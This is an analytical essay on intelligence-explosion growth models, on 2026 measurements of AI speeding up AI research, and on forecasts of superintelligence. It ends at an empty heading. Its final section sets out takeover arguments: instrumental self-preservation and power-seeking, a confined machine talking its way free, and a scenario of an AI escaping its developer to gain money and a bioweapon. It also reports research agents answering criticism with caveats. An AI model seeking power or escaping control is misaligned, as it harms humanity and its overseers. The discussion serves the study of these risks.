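With a fixed number of researchers, growth in this equation is slower than exponential whenever β is above zero. AI changes this result because better software increases the supply of research labour. If AI systems do all the research, then L = CA, where C is the available computing power and A is the efficiency with which the software turns it into research labour. Substituting this for L gives A the exponent r = 1 + λ − β, which is greater than 1 exactly when λ is greater than β.

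Suppose λ is 0.7, so that doubling the labour multiplies progress by about 1.6. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A also makes ideas harder to find, which alone cuts the proportional growth rate by about a quarter. The extra labour more than makes up for this, and r is 1.3. If β is 0.9, the cut is nearly a half, which the extra labour cannot make up for, and r is 0.8. These values of r are the two exponents in the example above.

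Ord points out that if A is efficiency, the equation models an explosion in the quantity of roughly human-level research labour, not in intelligence. He calls this an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion". He treats it as something of a lower bound on what might happen, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. That is reasonable, but the equation does not model minds that are better in kind than human ones, so it takes a further argument to get from more researchers to a superintelligence.

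Estimates of the exponent come from the history of AI research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the ratio λ/β, also called r, which passes 1 when Ord's exponent does. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If AI systems did all the work, the ratio stayed at these levels and no other bottleneck emerged, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months.

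The estimates are very uncertain. Li and colleagues turned one published range for the ratio, from 0.73 to 2.09, into a probability distribution. The ratio had a 74 per cent chance of exceeding 1. In those cases, the time to the singularity had a median of about 17 months, but it exceeded five years in 15 per cent of them and ten years in 7 per cent, because growth takes a long time to run away when the ratio is barely above 1. Li and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not a forecast, but the figures are a useful warning that a ratio above 1 does not mean an explosion is near.

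### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Under the law dA/dt = kA^r, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. The time A takes to become infinite is the sum of its doubling times. With r = 1.3, each doubling takes about 19 per cent less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. If instead dA/dt = A log A, the time for the nth doubling shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, and the total has no limit. A still grows faster than any exponential, because its logarithm grows exponentially, but it remains finite at all times.

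Ord suggests that such an equation could arise if each of A AI researchers benefits a little from the others' work and so contributes in proportion to log A. Total progress would then be proportional to A log A. Kurzweil preferred this form because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord concedes that few equations fall between exponential growth and a singularity, and that slightly stronger diminishing returns would rule this one out.

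The case for growth without a singularity becomes much stronger once the model includes the time each improvement takes. The equations above are continuous, so any gain in ability speeds up research immediately. In reality, someone has to design, train and deploy a better system before it can contribute. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time. It could be seconds for a system that rewrites the software tools around it, months for a new way of training models, and decades for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips.

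Suppose that r = 2, k = 1 per year and A starts at 1. In continuous time, A equals 1/(1 − t). It reaches 2 after six months and 10 after about 11 months, and it becomes infinite at the end of the year. If the same improvement instead arrives in yearly steps, each adding A² to the system's ability, A goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million after five years. A never becomes infinite in this case, because only finitely many steps happen before any given date and each step adds a finite amount.

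Ord's general result is that a process made of steps has a singularity only if it meets two conditions. The steps must shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them take a finite total time, and their gains must add up to more than any finite level. If the nth step takes time in proportion to 1/n, there is no singularity, even if every step multiplies A by 2^A. But if it takes time in proportion to 1/n^1.01, there is one, even if the nth step adds only 1/n to A. A singularity therefore depends much more on shortening the steps than on increasing what each step achieves.

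Doubling times can shrink toward zero without a singularity. In the example with yearly steps, A doubles about every ten weeks on average in the fourth year and about every five weeks in the fifth, although each generation still takes exactly a year. Anyone who plotted only the doubling times might wrongly predict a singularity.

Li and colleagues proved a similar result for a continuous version of Jones's equation, in which improved software joins the research effort only after a fixed delay. Any delay, however short, removes the singularity, but growth can still be very fast. With a delay of three months and a ratio of about 1.39, the logarithm of A eventually doubles roughly every six months. At that rate, a system 100 times as good as the original would be 10,000 times as good as the original six months later, and 100 million times as good six months after that.

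A finite-time singularity is very unlikely, since some minimum delay seems unavoidable. This is a good argument against a singularity in Chalmers's strict sense, but it does little to weaken Good's claim, which requires only a rapid rise in intelligence. Ord warns against taking comfort from this argument, because even a constant speed-up of research could be dangerous.

### The phases of an explosion

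Ord thinks it plausible that each round of improvement would raise ability by a roughly constant proportion, and that the time per round would fall until it reached some minimum. An explosion would then go through four phases. At first, humans do the research and growth is exponential at a human pace. As AI systems take over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and growth is faster than exponential. Once the rounds reach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential again, but at a machine's pace. Finally, growth levels off as ability approaches a ceiling.

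Suppose, for example, that each round raises A by half, that the first round takes a year, and that each later round takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. With no minimum length for a round, infinitely many rounds would fit into ten years. If no round can take less than a month, the rounds stop getting shorter after a little over nine years, when A is about 17,000 times its starting value. From then on A grows exponentially, but at about 130-fold a year, so a person living through it would hardly notice the change.

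The limit on self-improvement could lie at very different levels. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to gain knowledge and could not predict some chaotic systems. Ord lists lower limits that a system might reach first, such as the best possible performance of silicon chips or of neural networks, and the absence of data about some subjects. He criticises people who tacitly assume that an intelligence explosion would continue to perfect rationality and then predict the resulting system's behaviour from that assumption. An explosion that began in one kind of system might stop well below the level that another kind could reach.

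Progress could also slow before the minimum generation time or the ceiling takes effect, if some stages of research are hard to automate. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. Developers can partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, but the group found no direct evidence of how far that can go.

### What the curve measures

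The growth laws treat A as a number, but there is no agreed scale for measuring intelligence. The same progress can look exponential on one scale and steady on another. In chess, for example, a steady rise in rating corresponds to an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Ord argues that many measures of AI progress have this problem, and that people often fail to discuss which scale is more natural.

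If a quantity becomes infinite on a certain date, so does its logarithm. A finite-time singularity on one scale is therefore also a singularity on the other. However, growth that is faster than exponential on one scale may be slower than exponential on the other, so a report that AI is improving "faster than exponentially" means little without a stated scale.

With other pairs of measures, one becomes infinite while the other stays finite. If a system makes fewer and fewer mistakes until, on some date, it makes none, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite on that date, but its success rate only reaches 100 per cent. Ord compares this to the first mathematical description of a black hole, which had a singularity at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that this singularity came from their choice of coordinates.

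Ord applies the point to the time horizon, a popular measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at tasks like those in the test. It might still be poor at learning from few examples or at having original ideas, and another system might solve much harder problems with much less computing.

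Measurements over a limited period also leave out levels of A that no system has reached, and whether a process ends in a singularity depends on how it behaves at every level. Strong growth so far is evidence for an explosion, and weak growth is evidence against one, but Ord argues that neither can settle the question unless one already knows the form of the equation.

An observer might have little warning of a singularity. Li and colleagues imagined someone who watches improvements arrive one at a time and has to decide whether their rate is steady or increasing. They made the test easy by telling the observer in advance the starting rate and how much it would rise with each improvement if it were increasing. Even so, if each improvement doubles ability, then at the published central estimates roughly nine-tenths of the expected time to the singularity would pass before the observer could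 decide with 95 per cent reliability. Smaller and more frequent improvements would give an earlier warning.

### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

The formula r = 1 + λ − β includes labour but leaves out computing power ("compute"), which AI researchers need in large amounts to test their ideas by training experimental models. Software can quickly multiply the number of artificial researchers, but new chips and data centres take years to build. If a million new researchers share the same machines for their experiments, they may achieve little more than a thousand would.

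Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour, and companies respond by using 3 per cent more compute per worker, σ is 3. Inputs are called substitutes when σ is above 1, because plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits output.

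The value of σ makes a large difference when one input grows and the other does not. In an example where labour and compute have equal weight and both start at 1, compute stays fixed while labour grows to 100 times its initial level. If σ is 2, research output rises to about 30 times its initial level. If σ is 0.5, it rises to 1.98 times that level, and no amount of labour can more than double it.

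In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out when improvements in software alone could cause runaway growth. If compute and labour are substitutes (σ > 1), growth explodes when λ exceeds β, the familiar condition. If they are complements (σ < 1), growth explodes only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. But then a fixed team of humans could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. In practice, a software-only explosion therefore depends on whether σ is above or below 1.

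They tried to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Their basic model gave a σ of 2.58. At that value, compute and labour are strong substitutes and an explosion is possible. Their alternative model assumes that research on larger models needs larger experiments, so it counts experiments close to the size of the leading models instead of the raw amount of compute. This model gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

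The two results differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Compute became much cheaper, and companies used far more of it per employee, as one would expect if compute and labor are substitutes. But the leading models grew so fast that a single experiment at their scale became more expensive. The data cannot show which description is right. The data are also weak, because Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always spent a third as much compute on research as on training, and estimated many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources.

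The answer depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Chan and colleagues report that small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, but that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models and might improve their methods with more research. If AI systems became very good at such extrapolation, they would ease the bottleneck. The historical data could not show this effect because humans did nearly all the work in the period they cover.

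### Conditions for acceleration that sustains itself

Two papers from the autumn of 2026 replace the single exponent with more detailed conditions. Both examine when AI progress would keep speeding up even with a fixed number of human researchers and fixed compute. This question is more useful than whether anything becomes infinite, because it does not depend on generation times shrinking to zero.

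*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) breaks the feedback into separate links. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help people find better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the output when the input changes by 1 per cent. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. A second, shorter loop is the effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones. This effect is weak because ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates by itself when the strengths of the loops add up to more than 1.

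The elasticities can change, so an acceleration may be temporary. If AI systems can improve only one of two processes that training needs, the other eventually becomes a bottleneck. Some components also have limited room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues also separate the narrow abilities that AI research needs from the broad abilities that the rest of the economy needs. Only the narrow ones feed back into the loop. AI systems might therefore improve rapidly at optimising algorithms, and perhaps at mathematics and programming, but slowly at work whose results are harder to check. However, more capable systems earn more money, which pays for more chips and data. This adds further loops that could push the total above 1.

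Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. On their figures, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. In roughly the period since Anthropic launched its coding tool in February 2025, Claude models gained 16 points, and by the end of it Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up. That is about 9 per cent per point, and the engineers probably overestimated their gains.

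The result is evidence that the loop was not strong enough over that period as a whole. It is weaker evidence about the present, because 9 per cent is an average and the effect of each point appears to be rising. The 15 per cent threshold is also uncertain, because it rests on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple each year. If inputs have been growing faster, each unit of research achieves less than assumed, and the threshold is higher.

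Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to measuring research labour as a single quantity. Jones's equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. Likewise, a huge number of copies of a mediocre AI system need not match one excellent researcher.

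Tadepalli's model divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI systems can do, and efficiency is how much work they do with a given amount of compute. An intelligence explosion requires both to improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress. Improving capability alone spreads the same compute over more tasks, so the supply of artificial labour does not grow.

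Each requirement is expressed as a number that must exceed 1. For efficiency, the number is how many times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Tadepalli estimates it at 1.07 (range 0.45 to 2.52). For capability, the number measures how fast the shrinking share of tasks done by humans raises the limit on total research. The estimate is 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22). Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and in 49 per cent of the draws both numbers exceeded 1.

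The 49 per cent figure reflects how widely the published estimates disagree, and the threshold happens to lie in the middle of them. Tadepalli stresses that the figure is not the probability of an explosion. A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would also remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing everything else in the model would.

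Tadepalli's division into tasks only partly solves the problem that Ord raised about efficiency and intelligence. Within each task, the model still equates doing the work brilliantly with doing it adequately but more efficiently. An AI system with better judgement than any human about which research to pursue would count only as an efficient one, so the model leaves out an intelligence explosion driven by superhuman insight. It also leaves out the compute that experiments need, so AI companies could meet both of Tadepalli's conditions and still have AI researchers waiting for machines to test their ideas on.

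## Measurements and forecasts of AI doing AI research

The growth models depend on how much AI systems contribute to AI research, which nobody could measure until recently. In 2026 several groups tried to measure it. Some gave research problems to agents, which are AI systems that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser. Others measured how much faster human researchers work with AI. The results look contradictory at first, because agents have done badly at research on their own while the companies that use them report large gains.

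### Agents working alone

Agents do best when a program can score every attempt. One common test is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had 18 leading models work autonomously on a version of it, making 153 attempts of up to eight days each on eight powerful chips. The company is not convinced that methods discovered this way would carry over to training real models. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a Prime Intellect experiment of this kind among several in which agents beat expert humans. Cunningham and colleagues found a similar pattern in developers' reports on their own models, which generally outperform people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem but solve few complex debugging problems.

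In tests from May 2026, AI agents were noticeably better at tuning a system than at producing a new method that held up in a controlled comparison. Although they could see strong existing methods and had several chances to improve their own, they remained far from reliably matching methods designed by people.

Kirgis and colleagues used a broader test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but was not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answer. They then asked the paper's authors, who had spent months on the same problem, to grade the agent's work as they would grade a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues did this for two papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model's input no longer resembles its training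 data. For each paper, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and further credit for chips to run experiments on.

The authors rejected both results, giving one a score of 2 out of 6 and the other a 1. The agents had handled nearly all the engineering on their own. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors had started with, but they dropped the most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewing tools pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the work. Both agents stopped with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

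Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had done the work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. However, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Conference reviewing is also noisy, and when NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions. But noise can't easily explain scores of 1 and 2 from such well-informed graders.

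Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much AI development depends on open-ended research of this kind, and this is a bigger uncertainty. If most progress comes from tuning systems against clear scores, agents already have much of the skill needed.

### Why more code does not mean equally fast research

The companies' own figures are far more dramatic. Anthropic says that the lines of code added per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. It also announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, though Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI left this out of its 81-page technical report on the models.

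Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill", according to *2027*, a personal blog post by therandomarchivist. But in its published description of Gemini 4 Argon, which FutureSearch quotes, Google rates the model below the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research.

Writing code is only part of AI research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has divided the research at a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and hopes to track how much of each one AI can do. The tasks other than coding limit how much AI can speed up research by writing code. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, and AI takes over 80 per cent of that code, which would have taken the researcher 16 hours. If checking the AI's code takes half as long as writing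 it, the researcher still needs 8 hours for checking, 4 for the remaining code and 20 for everything else. A week's work now takes 32 hours, so research is only 1.25 times as fast.

| Change in the 20 hours of coding | Hours for a week's work | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes 80% of the code, and checking takes half as long as writing | 32 | 1.25 |
| AI writes 80% of the code, and nobody checks it | 24 | 1.67 |
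| All coding is eight times as fast | 22.5 | 1.78 |
| Coding takes no time | 20 | 2.00 |

The calculation assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. When code takes less effort to produce, they may use more of it, for example by running an experiment instead of debating whether it is worth running. Thomas Kwa allowed for this in a note that METR (2026) published in July. He assumed that coding had taken half of researchers' time and that they now produced eight times as much code. A standard economic formula then gives a speed-up of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the figure falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

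Kwa's estimates exceed the limit of 2 in the table because they start from how much code people produce. If other work strictly limited research, researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code, so an eightfold increase suggests they have found ways to use the extra code. But this only follows if a line of code is worth as much as before. AI systems may write longer programs, and Kwa says finding out would require Anthropic's internal data. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

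A controlled trial avoids these problems by comparing the same kind of work with and without AI. In the best-known one, which METR published in 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when allowed to use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. The trial tested tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is out of date. The developers' mistaken belief still matters because most later evidence consists of people's estimates of their own speed.

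Those estimates have risen quickly. Technical workers whom METR surveyed in early 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. By October, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with another model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence because employees had answered quick polls on a workplace chat service and because individual speed is not a measure of the company's speed. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in its May review of the company's February risk report, where it recommended a bigger sample and pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

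### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about a whole company. METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

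The main published evidence of faster progress is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's published estimate was 1.7, but METR included newer, unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the released models alone could be read as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that the unreleased ones make this reading much harder to defend.

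Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Ord also reached 1.4, using a different method, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. He pointed out that one of the models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the test scores were only the part Anthropic had allowed it to publish.

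METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of it, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check this figure and have to trust METR's judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might help others to go faster.

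Anthropic employees told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them. By Anthropic's own count, Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish by August, under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year. Human researchers choose the problems and notice when an approach has failed, while the agents do the engineering they are good at. This helps explain how a company could double its pace with agents whose papers Kirgis's graders rejected.

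Anthropic's test scores began rising about twice as fast around October 2025 and then continued at that steady pace. A single lasting improvement in working methods could produce the same pattern, so the scores do not show that progress will keep accelerating. The economic models also give conflicting results. In September, Cunningham and colleagues estimated the feedback at 9 per cent per point of ability, about three-fifths of the 15 per cent needed to sustain an acceleration. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. METR's findings are a reason to think the feedback has strengthened, but they do not show that it has passed the threshold.

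METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the assessment and is not confident in this conclusion. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The extrapolation is naive because it assumes compounding, which a single doubling cannot establish.

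### Klainerman's objection

Klainerman accepts that AI systems can already improve parts of themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine repeatedly modifies its own coding software and tests the changes on programming problems, and some changes also make it better at modifying itself. AlphaEvolve improves algorithms, including some that developers use to train the language model inside it. Klainerman considers these human-directed improvements radically different from a process that sustains itself without continuing human intervention.

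He compares the problem with the effort to create life from ordinary chemicals. After seventy years, chemists can make many of a cell's components but cannot assemble them into a cell that reproduces and evolves. Reactions that work separately can fail when combined. In one experiment on making lipids, the fatty molecules in cell membranes, adding another compound sharply reduced the yield. Improved components of an AI system might likewise never combine into a self-sustaining process.

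Klainerman also doubts that optimisation can produce new concepts. Present systems get better at meeting goals that people set, such as predicting the next word or writing faster code. He asks what goal of this kind could have led from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. He expects that, for the foreseeable future, humans will make the major improvements in AI that need new ideas.

The best reply to the first argument is that a self-sustaining acceleration, as Cunningham and colleagues define it, does not require human researchers to leave. A cell has to work without a chemist moving its molecules, whereas an AI company already works because people connect its parts, and it can automate those parts one at a time. If METR is right, this automation has already sped up the whole process. Klainerman's analogy is therefore a reason to doubt that AI research will soon run without humans,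 but only a weak reason to doubt that it will accelerate.

His argument about new ideas is harder to answer. He lists judging when to persist, change direction or give up among the human abilities that intelligence tests don't measure, and Kirgis's agents failed at this. But natural selection favours only survival and reproduction, and it produced people who invented calculus, so a process can create an ability that nobody specified as its goal. Some evidence also suggests that AI judgement is improving. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. However, the company ran this test itself, and choosing well between next steps is still far short of inventing general relativity.

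### Dated forecasts

Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century, but none did. In 1993 Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Superhuman intelligence did not arrive before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away. Kurzweil's dates of 2029 for human-level machine intelligence and 2045 for its merger with human intelligence have not yet arrived either.

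Recent forecasts give much nearer dates. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) estimated a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously will exist by the end of 2028. Part of his evidence was METR's time horizon, which rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026, doubling roughly every four or five months.

In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, reportedly expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years. He uses the term for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In November his co-founder Shane Legg provisionally put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 per cent. Neither man was forecasting an intelligence explosion. A machine could match human abilities and still have difficulty improving itself, so these dates are more relevant to Vinge's superhuman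 minds than to Good's runaway self-improvement.

*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, comes closer to forecasting Good's process. In its darker ending, as 80,000 Hours describes it, AI is superintelligent by the end of 2027 and humans have lost any real chance of controlling their future. A scenario describes one possible course of events, not its probability. FutureSearch gives a chance of about 30 per cent to a narrower event, that Google will report crossing one of its own thresholds for automated or accelerated AI research by late 2027.

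Forecasts that rest on the same evidence can also be wrong for the same reason. According to 80,000 Hours, METR's report led several people who study AI risk to expect superintelligence sooner. Shlegeris now thinks there is about a one in three chance that companies will build it within a year, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt also moved towards much earlier dates. If Anthropic's true speed-up is 1.4, both forecasts will have less support.

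### What surveys of researchers measure

Surveys draw on more people, but their results depend heavily on the question. In a 2025 survey of 25 AI experts, 23 said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, according to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026). Twenty called it a "severe and urgent" risk. Someone who gives an explosion a 5 per cent chance can agree that it "could" happen, so the first result doesn't show that the experts thought it likely. A sample of 25 is also weak evidence of the views of the field as a whole.

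In a pilot study the same year, METR asked how likely it was that the pace of growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. Effective compute combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the software. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance, and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at predicting events, gave 8 per cent. Either answer is compatible with the views of the 23 experts in the other survey.

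In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran a much larger survey, of almost 3,000 AI researchers, which shows how much wording alone can change a forecast. As Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports, the researchers' combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When they were asked instead when machines could fully automate every occupation, the 50 per cent date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, yet they are 69 years apart. The answers also changed over time, as researchers had given 2060 as the date for tasks a year earlier.

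### How the forecasts have fared

Early enthusiasts expected too much too soon, but recent forecasts have more often underestimated progress. The researchers in the 2023 survey gave about even odds that by 2028 an AI system could, by itself, download an open language model and fine-tune it (train it a little further for a particular purpose). By the summer of 2026, one of Kirgis's agents was routinely fine-tuning open models in its experiments. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. *AI 2027*, which many readers thought alarmist, predicted that the speed-up METR found at Anthropic would come in early 2027, a few months later than METR dated it.

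Even specialists who know the details of a test struggle to predict its outcome a few weeks ahead. Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators to predict the results before seeing any. Nine of the eleven who answered one question wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix, underestimating the agents' engineering. The collaborators were right to doubt the agents' judgement and the quality of their research. Their median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance was 30 per cent.

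No forecaster has a record of predicting intelligence explosions, because none has happened. Successful forecasts of test scores or coding ability show that a forecaster understands the current trend, but they don't show that the forecaster can predict whether it will become self-reinforcing. A forecast of self-reinforcing progress is no more reliable than the measurements and growth model behind it.

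## The argument that a superior intelligence would dominate

Several years before Ulam published von Neumann's remark, Alan Turing said that he expected machines to take control. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, he said that once machines began to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He argued that they would never die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He mentioned Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose inhabitants have destroyed their machines for fear of being overtaken. Turing gave reasons why machines would think better than people, but he did not explain why they would want control or how they would get it.

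Vinge criticized Good's hope for a docile machine. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. One obvious difference is that humans would build the machine, while none of these animals built us. The comparison also does not show that the machine would dominate us, because a machine that ignored us would not be our tool either.

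Vinge thought that neither confinement nor built-in rules would help. He argued against confinement with the example of the fast-thinking prisoner, whose advice to his masters sets him free. He objected to rules because any strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than one without them, so competitors would build the unrestricted kind. He did not argue that a machine would break its rules.

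Vinge was answering Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology. Vinge reports that Drexler agreed that superhuman intelligence was coming and that it threatened the human status quo, but thought people could surround such machines with rules or physical barriers and examine their results before using them. Checking results works best when an answer is hard to find but easy to check, as with a mathematical proof. It works less well for advice on running an economy, where a mistake might take years to show.

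### The modern argument

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the best-known modern version of the argument. In general terms, it has five premises:

1. Some AI system will become far more capable than humans.
2. Its final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake, will differ from ours. The usual support for this is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
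3. It will have reasons to seek power. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation.
4. It will be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and with it control of the world.
5. Humans will have no adequate defence.

If all five premises are true, the system will subjugate or displace us. Someone can find every premise likely and still doubt this conclusion. If each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is only 33 per cent. At 95 per cent each, it is 77 per cent. However, humans could lose control in a way the premises do not cover, for example by gradually handing over decisions to systems that never sought power.

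People often use a shorter version of this argument, in which the gap in intelligence is enough by itself. A vastly more intelligent entity could model, predict and exploit us, the argument goes, so we could not control it or negotiate with it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of steps, finds this version in six chains from four speakers. In another 14 chains, from 12 speakers, the reasoning runs through goals and the pursuit of power, much as above. The shorter version shows at most that a machine could dominate humans, because whether it would do so depends on its goals.

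Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the most uncompromising case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies grow AI systems rather than design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system behaves well, but nobody understands what the numbers do or can tell from them what preferences the system has. They expect training to produce strange preferences that only loosely match its target. Similarly, natural selection favoured humans who reproduced, but humans invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners.

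They argue that a superintelligence with such preferences would have reason to kill people even if it did not hate them, because happy and free people would almost never be the most efficient way to get what it wanted, and it would have other uses for the energy and materials that people need. They do not claim to know how it would win, but they tell a story in which an AI escapes from its developer and acquires money, human helpers and a biological weapon. They also think humanity would get only one attempt at building a superintelligence safely, because engineers cannot learn from a failure that kills everyone.

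The example of evolution shows that a process can select for one thing and produce minds that want another. It is weaker evidence that those minds would want nothing the process selected for, since most people still want children. AI developers can also test a system and change its training as they go, which natural selection could not do. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore requires both imperfect training and a mind that pursues its odd preferences so thoroughly that it leaves no room for anything else.

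### How a definition can settle the question

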